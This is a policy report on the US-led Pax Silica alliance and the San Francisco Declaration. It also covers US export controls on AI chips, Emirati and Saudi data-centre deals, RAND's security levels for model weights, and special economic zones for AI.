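The United States launched Pax Silica at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, lists seven first signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* counts eleven, and the Elcano Royal Institute includes the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the founders, although neither signed until 2026.

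The signatories agree to cooperate on minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure, and to rely less on vulnerable supply chains. The European Commission confirmed that the declaration is a political statement without legal force, according to the Global Times article *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026). De Leeuw and Rezvani complain in *Nederland slaapwandelt de Amerikaanse AI-hegemonie in* that the Dutch government could sign the declaration without asking parliament because it is not a treaty.

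In return, a signatory gets a seat in the discussions, closer contact with investors from other member states and perhaps priority in a shortage, but no right to American chips or models. The suspension of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 showed this when it affected Europe just as the EU was preparing to join. "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe," a Commission spokesman told Euronews (2026). A State Department representative replied that the United States could pursue technological dominance and protect critical technologies at the same time, and that Pax Silica was built on that understanding, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

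The Netherlands was in a similar position. It signed on 23 June, the same week it was lobbying Washington against a bill that would let the United States block some of ASML's sales to China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). Membership left the Dutch exposed to the bill but still free to oppose it. A government that joins should expect to keep negotiating over its own chokepoint.

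### From seven signatories to 24 countries

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. The largest group joined in June, around the second summit in Washington. Tao names the Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama among the new members and counts 24 member countries in total. ITIF counted 25 signatories in August, presumably because it included the EU.

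The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) lists the reasons as stronger supply chains for chips, new opportunities for European companies, and a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty". According to Tao, France instead saw Pax Silica as a threat to sovereignty and described it as an attempt to "colonize Europe", since the EU wants to depend less on foreign suppliers, including American ones.

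Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the best AI chips, has no clear status in Pax Silica. The Elcano Royal Institute lists it as a guest, while Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts it as part of the group alongside the 24 countries and the EU. The ambiguity may be deliberate, since a formal seat for Taiwan would provoke Beijing and could put off members that want good relations with China.

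### The statement on AI opportunity

Thirty-five countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity at the June summit. ITIF describes the statement's aims as wider access to AI, faster development and deployment, and better digital infrastructure. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the signatories also commit to policies that favour growth over strict regulation.

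This second commitment has little to do with supply chains. If a country signs mainly to attract investment in a mine or a port, the United States could later cite the statement when that country's parliament debates a law on testing frontier models. The statement would not make such a law illegal, but the government would have to explain the apparent change in policy. Before signing, the government should state in writing that safety testing is compatible with the text.

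The EU has set similar limits elsewhere. A week after it joined Pax Silica, its officials were preparing a separate technology dialogue with Washington, and one of them told Axios that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation" (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed a more demanding text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026) reproduces the State Department's list of signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. These are the seven countries that signed at the launch and the three that joined in the following two months.

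The ten agree that economic security is fundamental to national security, and that they will protect two kinds of asset together:

- **Sensitive technologies** include goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and manufacturing capabilities that are essential to AI supply chains. They include anything that would give a hostile buyer or thief a significant military advantage or undue economic leverage.
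- **Critical infrastructure** includes ports, transport, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories want to prevent disruption, hostile control and leaks of the data that passes through these systems.

They also want each country to enforce its own rules against outside access to these assets more strictly. But they have not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies or on joint export restrictions, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news portal article drawing on the Financial Times and Euronews.

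The definitions are so broad that much of a modern economy could fall under them. A port with a Chinese-owned terminal, for instance, might count as critical infrastructure under hostile control or as an ordinary commercial investment. Several EU countries asked for objective criteria because they feared that the US government would otherwise decide such cases. They had reason to worry, because in 2025 the Biden administration proposed chip export rules that would have given some EU countries better access than others. The Trump administration withdrew the rules before they took effect.

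Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) also reports a dispute over the term "Super Intelligence", President Trump's name for AI. The Commission wanted the text to say that the EU understood the term as "artificial intelligence", which is the term used in EU law. The final version has a footnote to this effect for some participants. The EU had not signed, so other governments can reasonably ask for similar clarifications before signing.

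The ten signatories propose five working groups. The right-hand column gives a suggested first result that would be useful to members and easy for outsiders to check.

| Working group | Useful first result |
|---|---|
| Policies that favour innovation | A comparison of members' permit and licensing times |
| Adoption of AI in key sectors | A joint trial in a poorer member state |
| Supply-chain cooperation | Shared stocks of one scarce mineral |
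| Safe harbours and security hubs | Common security rules for industrial zones |
| Security and resilience | Published criteria for sensitive technology |

Helberg had promised in January that working groups would draw on each partner's expertise, but ten months later they were still proposals. The group on hubs may have the most difficult start, since tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against a hub the alliance plans there, according to Maxwell (2026), *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*.

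### Who has signed since

American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within a week of the ceremony. On 11 November, EU member states had authorised the Commission to negotiate, but they did not finish coordinating in time for it to sign on the 15th.

The wait has lasted longer than Washington expected. On 25 November a Chinese state newspaper still referred to the United States and nine partners. De Leeuw and Rezvani, writing shortly before a Dutch parliamentary debate scheduled for 10 December, say the Netherlands is about to sign. They want parliament to discuss the declaration first, because they think Pax Silica conflicts with digital autonomy, the subject of the debate.

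The Dutch signature matters more than most because without the Netherlands the ten lack ASML's lithography machines. The United States and Japan make many of the other machines that chip factories need. The ten also depend on Taiwan for the main factories.

### What Washington has announced and what it has funded

American foreign aid passes through four stages: the administration announces a plan, Congress appropriates the money, the responsible department commits it to a recipient by contract or grant, and the recipient is paid. A partner country can count on the money only once the department has committed it. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) traces two projects through these stages up to 17 November.

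| Project | What the State Department announced | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | In March, an intention to provide $250 million for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains | No confirmed appropriation, commitment or payment |
| Silicon Highway, a cargo-verification system that starts in Panama | In August, a competition for up to $50 million | No confirmed winner |

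The fund is small for its purpose, since $250 million is about 0.4% of what the IEA estimates the world needs to invest in rare earths alone. The State Department also hopes to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds, and two members, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, have large sovereign wealth funds. A promise from members to buy a refinery's output could do more to attract such investors than the fund would.

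Silicon Highway would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to flag those that look risky. Approved cargo would pass through faster. The system could help customs officers find smuggled chips, which would also be necessary to enforce any limit on AI development. It could also harm an honest company by wrongly rating its cargo as risky, so Panama should insist on a right of appeal and on control over its own customs data.

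The funding notice for Silicon Highway was unclear about how much money was available. It allowed up to three awards of at most $50 million each but gave the total as $0, while the State Department told applicants that $50 million would cover both Panama and later expansion to other countries. Companies had only eight days to apply, which favoured those that already had a system to offer. Bureaucracy Times searched for a grant and did not find one, but cautions that one may exist.

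A Senate committee said in an explanatory statement that it wants the State Department to produce a strategy covering Pax Silica, but Congress has not made this a legal requirement. A government that has been promised a project should ask which account will fund it and whether the department has already committed that money.

### Choices for members

Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 24 countries in just over six months, which would hardly have been possible with a binding treaty. But because its declaration is not binding, no member can insist on supplies in a crisis. The best solution is probably to keep the declaration as it is and make particular deals binding, such as a contract that reserves part of a refinery's output for members. Companies and banks need such contracts anyway before they build or lend.

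A similar compromise is possible for export controls. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that he wanted trusted partners to help set the controls, so that they would apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". Members could at least agree to warn one another before cutting off the supply of a chip, mineral or model. In an emergency the warning might come only hours ahead, but that would still give a hospital or bank some time to switch suppliers.

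The alliance now has a broad membership and a smaller inner group, with 24 countries in the first declaration and ten in the second. This makes sense, because a mineral exporter can benefit from investment without policing its ports as Washington would like. The split becomes a problem if the ten write the criteria and later expect the others to accept them. Countries outside the inner group should ask to join the working groups as observers, especially the one on security.

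Canada and Mexico belong to neither group, which Bean mentions as a common criticism, though the Elcano Royal Institute lists Canada as a guest. Both countries border the United States and Canada sells it gallium, so it is hard to find a supply-chain reason for leaving them out.

Members also need to know whether their companies can sell through the alliance or only buy. The United States is assembling export packages of everything from chips to AI services. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes these packages as led by American companies and mostly American in content. If a South Korean memory maker or a Dutch software company can supply part of a package, its country gains export markets by cooperating. Otherwise, the packages mainly help American companies sell to the other members.

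### Criticisms and replies

Bean criticises Pax Silica as non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, but still considers it the best-placed effort of its kind. That judgement is fair, since Chip 4 never reached a public agreement, but it is little guide to what Pax Silica will achieve.

A non-binding alliance suits the United States better than it suits Costa Rica or Kazakhstan. The United States can already enforce its wishes through its own export controls, but other members have no comparable way to hold it to its commitments.

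The benefits are least certain for poorer members. They can offer minerals or a shipping route, but so far they have been promised shares in a fund that Congress may not finance. Supporters can correctly reply that these countries give up little by signing and that a refinery takes years to build, but these are also reasons to negotiate early. A mineral exporter should ask for local processing, training and a minimum purchase price while Washington is still recruiting members, because the exporter will have less bargaining power once its ore is under contract.

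China objects mainly to being excluded. On 16 November its foreign ministry called AI the common wealth of humanity and rejected "small circles" drawn along ideological lines, 凤凰网 reports. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) argues that excluding China will also raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the members' own companies of markets. Ding Chun of Fudan University, quoted by Tao, warns that Europe may have to buy more American technology and submit to American rules.

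The argument about cost is partly right, though the IEA's figures suggest that manufacturers could afford the extra expense. China's appeal to openness is hard to reconcile with its export controls on minerals, which are why many members joined. The San Francisco Declaration's passages on economic coercion and "non-market" practices are clearly about China, though the declaration does not name it.

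The alliance is less closed than Beijing suggests. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and India has stayed free to deal with both sides. Beijing's criticism would be much stronger if Washington demanded that members leave Chinese organisations or remove Chinese equipment.

### Judging the alliance at the end of 2028

The following signs can help show whether Pax Silica works, which a long list of signatories will not do. Each sign has a starting point in late 2026.

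| Sign | Late 2026 | Good result by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoints | The Netherlands and Taiwan outside the San Francisco Declaration | The Netherlands has signed, and Taiwan has a working arrangement |
| Working groups | Five proposed | Each has named members, deadlines and a published result |
| Definitions | No common list of sensitive technologies | Public criteria that members can apply themselves |
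| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million announced, no confirmed payment | Money paid to named projects, with private investment alongside |
| Panama | No confirmed grant | Faster clearance, with published error rates and appeals |
| Poorer members | Offers of cooperation | Processing plants under construction, with committed buyers |
| Access to models | Allies cut off along with everyone else | Members receive a warning or an exemption |

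Over two years, evaluators should look for projects that went ahead because one member provided money and another agreed to buy the output. China's share of refining is a less useful measure over that period, because new plants take longer than two years to build and governments had begun to subsidise some of them before Pax Silica existed.

The alliance's first test may come much sooner, when China's suspension of its wider rare earth controls expires on 10 January 2027. If China lets the controls take effect, members with rare earth stocks will have to decide whether to share them, and the United States will have to decide how much priority to give allies when its own manufacturers are short.

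## Setting security terms for chips and data centres abroad

Members of an alliance such as Pax Silica can still face US restrictions on chips. On 15 November 2026, the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, announced a rule that requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore (BIS, 2026). The rule also covers data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The US sets such terms in its own export law, and countries that host foreign-supplied data centres have to bargain for exceptions.

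### From a ban on China to a worldwide quota

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A year later it closed loopholes and extended the rules to more products and countries, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). From November 2023 sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad also needed a licence, and the legal news service Mondaq confirms that this requirement remained in force.

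These controls would have achieved much less if Chinese factories could have bought their machines from other countries. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands, which already withheld ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, also restricted some of the older deep ultraviolet machines in September.

Washington then turned to the rest of the world. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* (2025) summarises them:

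- **Eighteen allies**, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, were exempt from the restrictions.
- **About 120 other countries** could import chips up to a cap. They included 17 of the 27 EU members, among them Poland.
- **Adversaries** such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not get the chips.

The cap for each country in the middle tier was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. Officials would presume approval of licences up to that amount and refusal beyond it. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so:

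TPP of one H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

country cap = 790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days, so a country that put its whole quota into one cluster could still have trained a very large model, though matching the largest known run would have taken more than nine months. The cap was also the same for every country in the tier, whether as large as India or as small as Malta.

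A government could double its country's cap by aligning its technology security with Washington's. Companies could also apply for their own allocations, which did not count against the host country's cap, but they had to meet requirements on ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity. These included FedRAMP High, the US standard for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains the company allocations. American cloud companies with the broadest authorisation had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the top tier.

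On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, according to the law firm Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Industry and several allies had protested against the rule. But its text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, so exporters had to rely on official guidance to know which parts still mattered.

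### The rules in force in December 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule and added new licence requirements. The rule was released in November and took effect on 19 November. The table combines it with earlier rules for China and the United Arab Emirates.

| Destination or use | Licence for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
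| Most US allies | None, unless the buyer is Chinese |
| China and Macau | Required; case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200, presumed refusal for better ones |
| Countries on US lists for security or missile concerns, such as Saudi Arabia | Required |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Required since November, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements |
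| United Arab Emirates | Required, except for the government and approved companies |
| Any data centre that gives Chinese companies large amounts of computing power | Required since November |

**Sales to China** became easier in January 2026, when BIS replaced presumed refusal with case-by-case review for some chips, including the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The seller has to certify that American customers have enough supply, and the buyer has to prevent unauthorised remote use, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An independent American laboratory tests samples from each batch. JD Supra, a legal news service, adds that shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships for use in the United States. If American customers received a million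 H200s, China could get up to 500,000, ten times the Diffusion Rule's cap for a friendly country. Under this limit, China would stay behind the United States but could still train frontier models.

**Remote access** was a gap in the controls for years. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese developer could legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. The November rule requires a licence for chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit also applies to several sites that work as one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting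 GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. Under the same assumptions as before, they would need 38 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about ten years to reach 10²⁶. The threshold is low enough to stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model at one foreign site. However, a company that rented just under the limit from several unconnected operators could still run many smaller jobs. Online shops and social networks may keep renting chips for their recommendation systems.

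Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. Morrison Foerster warn that BIS also makes contestable claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal, so operators cannot assume their old contracts are safe. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

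**The American AI exports programme**, created under an executive order of July 2025, promotes sales abroad. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications, and the government selects some and supports them with finance and diplomacy. The packages must still comply with export controls. A buyer gets a working system sooner, but may find it harder to replace one American part later.

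Members of Congress have proposed further limits. The Chip Security Act would require a way to confirm where exported chips are, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review sales to China. A third bill, on chipmaking machines, would put more pressure on ASML, and the Dutch government lobbied against it in June. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

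### Two Gulf deals

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of capacity, the largest planned outside the United States. G42, the Emirates' leading AI company, heads the consortium building the first gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Saudi Arabia founded its own company, Humain, the same month. Both countries started with licences of the same size, but the Emirates have since obtained much better terms.

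| | UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | Humain, Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 5 gigawatts | About 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 |
| Progress by December 2026 | Two buildings for the first 200 megawatts finished | AMD chips in use; up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia capacity on the way |
| Chips licensed in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, for G42 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |
| Access since July 2026 | No licence for approved companies | Still by licence |
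| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle for the first gigawatt | Humain |
| Users | Mainly American companies and Emirati institutions | Saudi and foreign customers |
| Who checks | BIS officer in the country, with Emirati authorities | BIS, under the licence conditions |

The two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi are entering commissioning, the tests before regular use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. At New Carlisle's ratio of chips to power, 200 megawatts would power the equivalent of about 135,000 H100s, nearly three times the Diffusion Rule's country cap. The full campus would exceed the cap more than sixtyfold. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the developer is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in the emirate of Ajman.

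The Emirates' new terms come from a July 2026 rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies, can import advanced chips without a licence. So can eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and its cloud company Core42 can do so only until 6 April 2027, unless they become American companies by then or BIS approves them again. Others can apply, and the US Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide.

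The rule controls who receives the chips much more closely than how well the recipients protect them. It sets no security standard for the buildings and no schedule of inspections. The law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) stresses that even approved companies need a licence to pass chips to a Chinese-owned firm. But the rule relies mainly on trust in a short list of companies and in the Emirati authorities, who work with the BIS officer to monitor trade.

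The Emirates gained that trust by offering what few other countries could. In May 2025 they promised to align their security rules with Washington's and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as their own. In justifying the July rule, BIS cited over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and Emirati help against Iran.

**Humain** has taken a more commercial route. It belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund and the oil company Aramco, which paid $2.6 billion for 49%, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts Humain plans with Nvidia are for an unnamed American customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the expansion at about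 27,000 chips, starting in late 2026. Each chip is at least twice as fast as an H100, so together they would exceed the Diffusion Rule's cap on computing power for a whole country.

Humain's AMD chips already serve customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, will be the first customer at a larger campus in Neom, a new development on the Red Sea (Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026)). Nebius rents computing power to its own customers, so Humain and BIS will have to identify those customers to know who uses the chips.

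### What RAND's security levels would demand

The chips in a data centre abroad are worth stealing, and so are the weights of the models that run on them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), published by the American research organisation RAND, sets out a five-level scale for protecting weights. Each level corresponds to the most capable attacker a developer can keep out. The right-hand column applies the scale to a data centre abroad.

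| Level | Attackers it should stop | What a foreign campus would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Locked doors, strong passwords, updated software |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Encrypted storage, secure logins, guards, regular security tests |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Weights on a few monitored systems, vetted staff, very few people with access |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence services | Isolated networks, chips that keep weights encrypted while in use, control over suppliers and repairs |
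| 5 | The same services' top-priority operations | Physical limits on how much data can leave, no outside network for the most sensitive work, government help with defence |

RAND thought that companies could not reach security level 5 without help from a government. At a foreign site, the host government may itself be a threat, because it controls the power supply, the police and the visas, and can order local staff to cooperate. An American developer that wanted level 4 or 5 in Abu Dhabi would have to keep Emirati intelligence out of a building on Emirati soil, and the Emirates would have to accept that.

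The required level should therefore depend on the most valuable weights at the site. Level 2 may be enough for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A site that runs a company's leading model for customers needs at least level 3, and preferably level 4, because it holds the full weights even if no training happens there. Training the next frontier model should require level 5, so for now it is poorly suited to any foreign campus. Each level also needs stricter measures than it did in 2024, because small groups can now use AI to find software flaws that once took a large team to find.

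RAND's scale deals with theft, but the Gulf sites also face missiles. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and a month later Iran's armed forces named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that the Emirates want to spread later parts of the project over smaller sites, some underground, with air defences. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan. Spreading the project out would help it survive an attack, but each additional site would also need guards, vetted staff and inspectors.

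### Quotas, licences and open sale

A supplier can set a quota for each country, judge each export separately, or sell to anyone not on a list of banned buyers. The best choice depends on how the supplier weighs three aims.

Licences work best, at least on paper, for **keeping chips from rivals**, because officials can ask who will own and use the chips. A quota limits how many chips can be diverted through one country, but a smuggler can buy in several. Open sale relies almost entirely on the seller's own checks. SemiAnalysis estimates that over 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China, about one and a half times New Carlisle's capacity. Supporters of open sale argue that buyers who cannot get American chips will turn to Huawei. This is a reasonable long-term concern, but Huawei currently makes too few chips to replace Nvidia's in many countries.

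Open sale is clearly the best way **to keep allies**. The Diffusion Rule divided the EU and showed some 120 governments that Washington did not fully trust them. Licensing offends fewer countries at once, but its decisions can look arbitrary. The November rule put Singapore, one of the first members of Pax Silica, on the same list as Indonesia and Brazil, which belong to China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Quotas at least let countries know in advance how much they can buy, although BIS had set no amounts beyond 2027.

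Quotas are the strongest option for **keeping frontier training at home**, especially when combined with a rule such as the requirement that American cloud companies keep half of their computing power in the United States. With open sale, chips go wherever electricity and capital are cheapest, which is increasingly abroad while American grids are short of power. Licences can keep training at home or let it move abroad. The Emirati deal ties growth abroad to investment in the United States, but it does not stop OpenAI from training a frontier model in Abu Dhabi.

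No single method does well on all three, so a supplier should combine them according to how much computing power is involved. Any buyer who is not banned could make small purchases without a licence. Above a threshold such as the 12 million TPP in the November rule, a site would need a licence with published conditions on users, security level and inspections. Quotas would apply only to individual sites, capping each site's computing power until it reaches level 4. This would treat Poland and Singapore alike if their data centres were equally secure, and it would allow quick approval of trusted operators. It would also require far more inspectors than one officer per country, and BIS would have to judge close partners' sites by the same standard as everyone else's.

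### What a host should ask for

The Emirates waited 14 months from the first announcement to licence-free access, and even that access rests on an American regulation. BIS can change such a rule without public consultation or the host's consent. A host that is about to spend billions on buildings should therefore seek a separate agreement between governments, with these terms:

- **Notice before a cut-off**, except in an emergency, and a right to keep using chips already installed while the two governments settle a dispute.
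- **A reserved share of the computing power** for local hospitals, universities and companies. If all of it goes to foreign customers, the host provides the land and electricity but has no more access to AI than before.
- **Clear criteria for approving local companies.** The condition that G42 become American shows how far a supplier may go without them.
- **A written inspection procedure** that states who may enter, what they may see and who pays. It protects the host from spying and gives the supplier better evidence than paperwork.
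- **A division of the cost of defence**, which the attacks of March 2026 have made a large item in the Gulf.

Humain's AMD chips protect it against problems at Nvidia, but not against a decision in Washington, because AMD and Nvidia need the same licences. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, warns that the Gulf has bet heavily on Nvidia. The company is in turmoil after a scandal involving its former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the November rule as the first policy response to the scandal.

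Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have a more urgent task, which is to get off the list BIS put them on because of the risk of diversion. BIS is considering import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. In its comments on the rule, due by 19 January 2027, each of the five should ask what evidence would get it removed and offer some of its own, such as customs records for every large chip shipment and joint visits to the data centres that received them.

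## Designing a special economic zone for AI

A host country that has agreed on security terms with its chip supplier still needs a site for the data centre, and many governments would choose a special economic zone. Zones offer lower taxes and faster permits, and may also let companies import equipment duty-free or hold land that foreigners normally cannot. But a zone cannot change another country's laws, so a data centre that imports servers duty-free may still need an American licence for the chips inside them.

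### What the record of zones shows

*Special Economic Zones*, a survey by the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), counted nearly 5,400 zones in 147 economies in 2018, up from about 500 in 1995. Many were partly empty, and some remained undeveloped for decades after governments created them.

Shenzhen is the special economic zone whose success other governments would most like to repeat. China set up the zone in 1980 and used it to try out reforms that the planned economy did not allow elsewhere, such as employment contracts and laws on foreign investment. By March 1981 it had attracted $400 million from abroad, according to Chen's *Change and continuity in special economic zones*. Shenzhen had two advantages that few zones share. Hong Kong's manufacturers were looking for cheaper labour just across the border, and the state paid for most of the construction. In 1979 the central government,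 its ministries and the province supplied 72% of the construction capital.

Most zones do much less for growth. The World Bank's *Special Economic Zones* (2017) compared 346 zones in 22 countries by how brightly they shone at night in satellite images, because reliable economic figures for single zones are scarce. It measured each zone against its own country:

relative growth = (zone's light in 2012 ÷ zone's light in 2007) ÷ (country's light in 2012 ÷ country's light in 2007)

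A zone scores 1.1 if its lights grew by 21% while the country's grew by 10% (1.21 ÷ 1.10). The average score was 0.98, so the typical zone grew about as fast as the country around it. Only 65 zones scored above 1.1, and about a quarter scored below 0.9. The true record is probably worse, since the sample left out zones that never took off.

Tax breaks made little difference to growth. Larger zones did better than smaller ones, and zones for simple, labour-intensive manufacturing did better than high-tech zones. Neighbouring areas benefited too, but the effect fell sharply beyond 20 kilometres. A peer-reviewed version of the study, *Towards economically dynamic Special Economic Zones in emerging countries* (Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong, 2019), also found that zones struggle to sustain their growth.

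Special economic zones usually fail for ordinary reasons. UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2019* lists remote sites, unreliable power, poor facilities and cumbersome procedures. Politics can also lead to a bad choice of site. *Location Is Everything*, an article from the American think tank CSIS, cites a study of 110 Chinese industrial parks. Around 30% of the parks, productivity in the surrounding area did not improve or fell slightly. Parks that officials had chosen for political reasons did worse.

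These studies are a better guide to chip packaging than to data centres. A data centre employs few people and emits little light, so a government would learn very little about its value from satellite images.

### Four uses for AI

| Use | What the zone mainly has to provide | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Making chips and equipment | Duty-free parts, reliable power, skilled workers | Penang, Malaysia |
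| Hosting compute | Land, a large grid connection, duty-free servers | Oman |
| Testing products | Rules that a regulator can adapt and supervise | EU sandboxes, Chinese pilot zones |
| Moving or storing data | Easier data exports, or protection by foreign law | Chinese free trade zones, Bahrain |

**Making chips and equipment** is closest to what zones have traditionally done. Penang opened a free trade zone in 1972, and Intel built its first assembly plant outside the United States there that year. The work was labour-intensive at first, and local suppliers developed around it over decades. A government that wants a chip industry should probably start with a stage of production its workers can already do, since high-tech zones have tended to disappoint.

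**Hosting compute** requires little more than land, power, cooling and a good network connection. Oman created an Artificial Intelligence Special Zone in Muscat on 30 April 2026, but it is not obviously designed for hosting compute. *Artificial Intelligence Special Zone in Muscat to drive digital economy* (Oman Observer, 2026) lists broad aims, such as supporting innovation and diversifying the economy. The site is near the airport, next to the headquarters of the Civil Aviation Authority (Prabhu, 2026, *Strategic airport location for Oman's AI Special Zone*).

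A developer plans to build a 45-megawatt data centre campus at Khazaen Economic City, outside the AI zone (Prabhu, 2026, *45MW AI data centre campus planned at Khazaen*). At New Carlisle's ratio of chips to power, the campus could run the equivalent of about 30,000 H100s. Oman therefore seems able to attract large data centres without putting them in a designated AI zone.

**Testing products** does not always require a special zone. Firms can instead use a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme for testing products for a limited time, sometimes under relaxed rules. Under the EU AI Act, a firm and a national authority agree on a test plan, and the authority advises the firm and writes a final report. A firm that follows the plan and the advice in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but it remains liable for harm to others.

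Each EU country must have at least one such sandbox, alone or with other countries. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, but an amendment that took effect six days before that date moved it to 2 August 2027. The European Commission's AI Office may also set up an EU-wide sandbox, with priority for smaller firms, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

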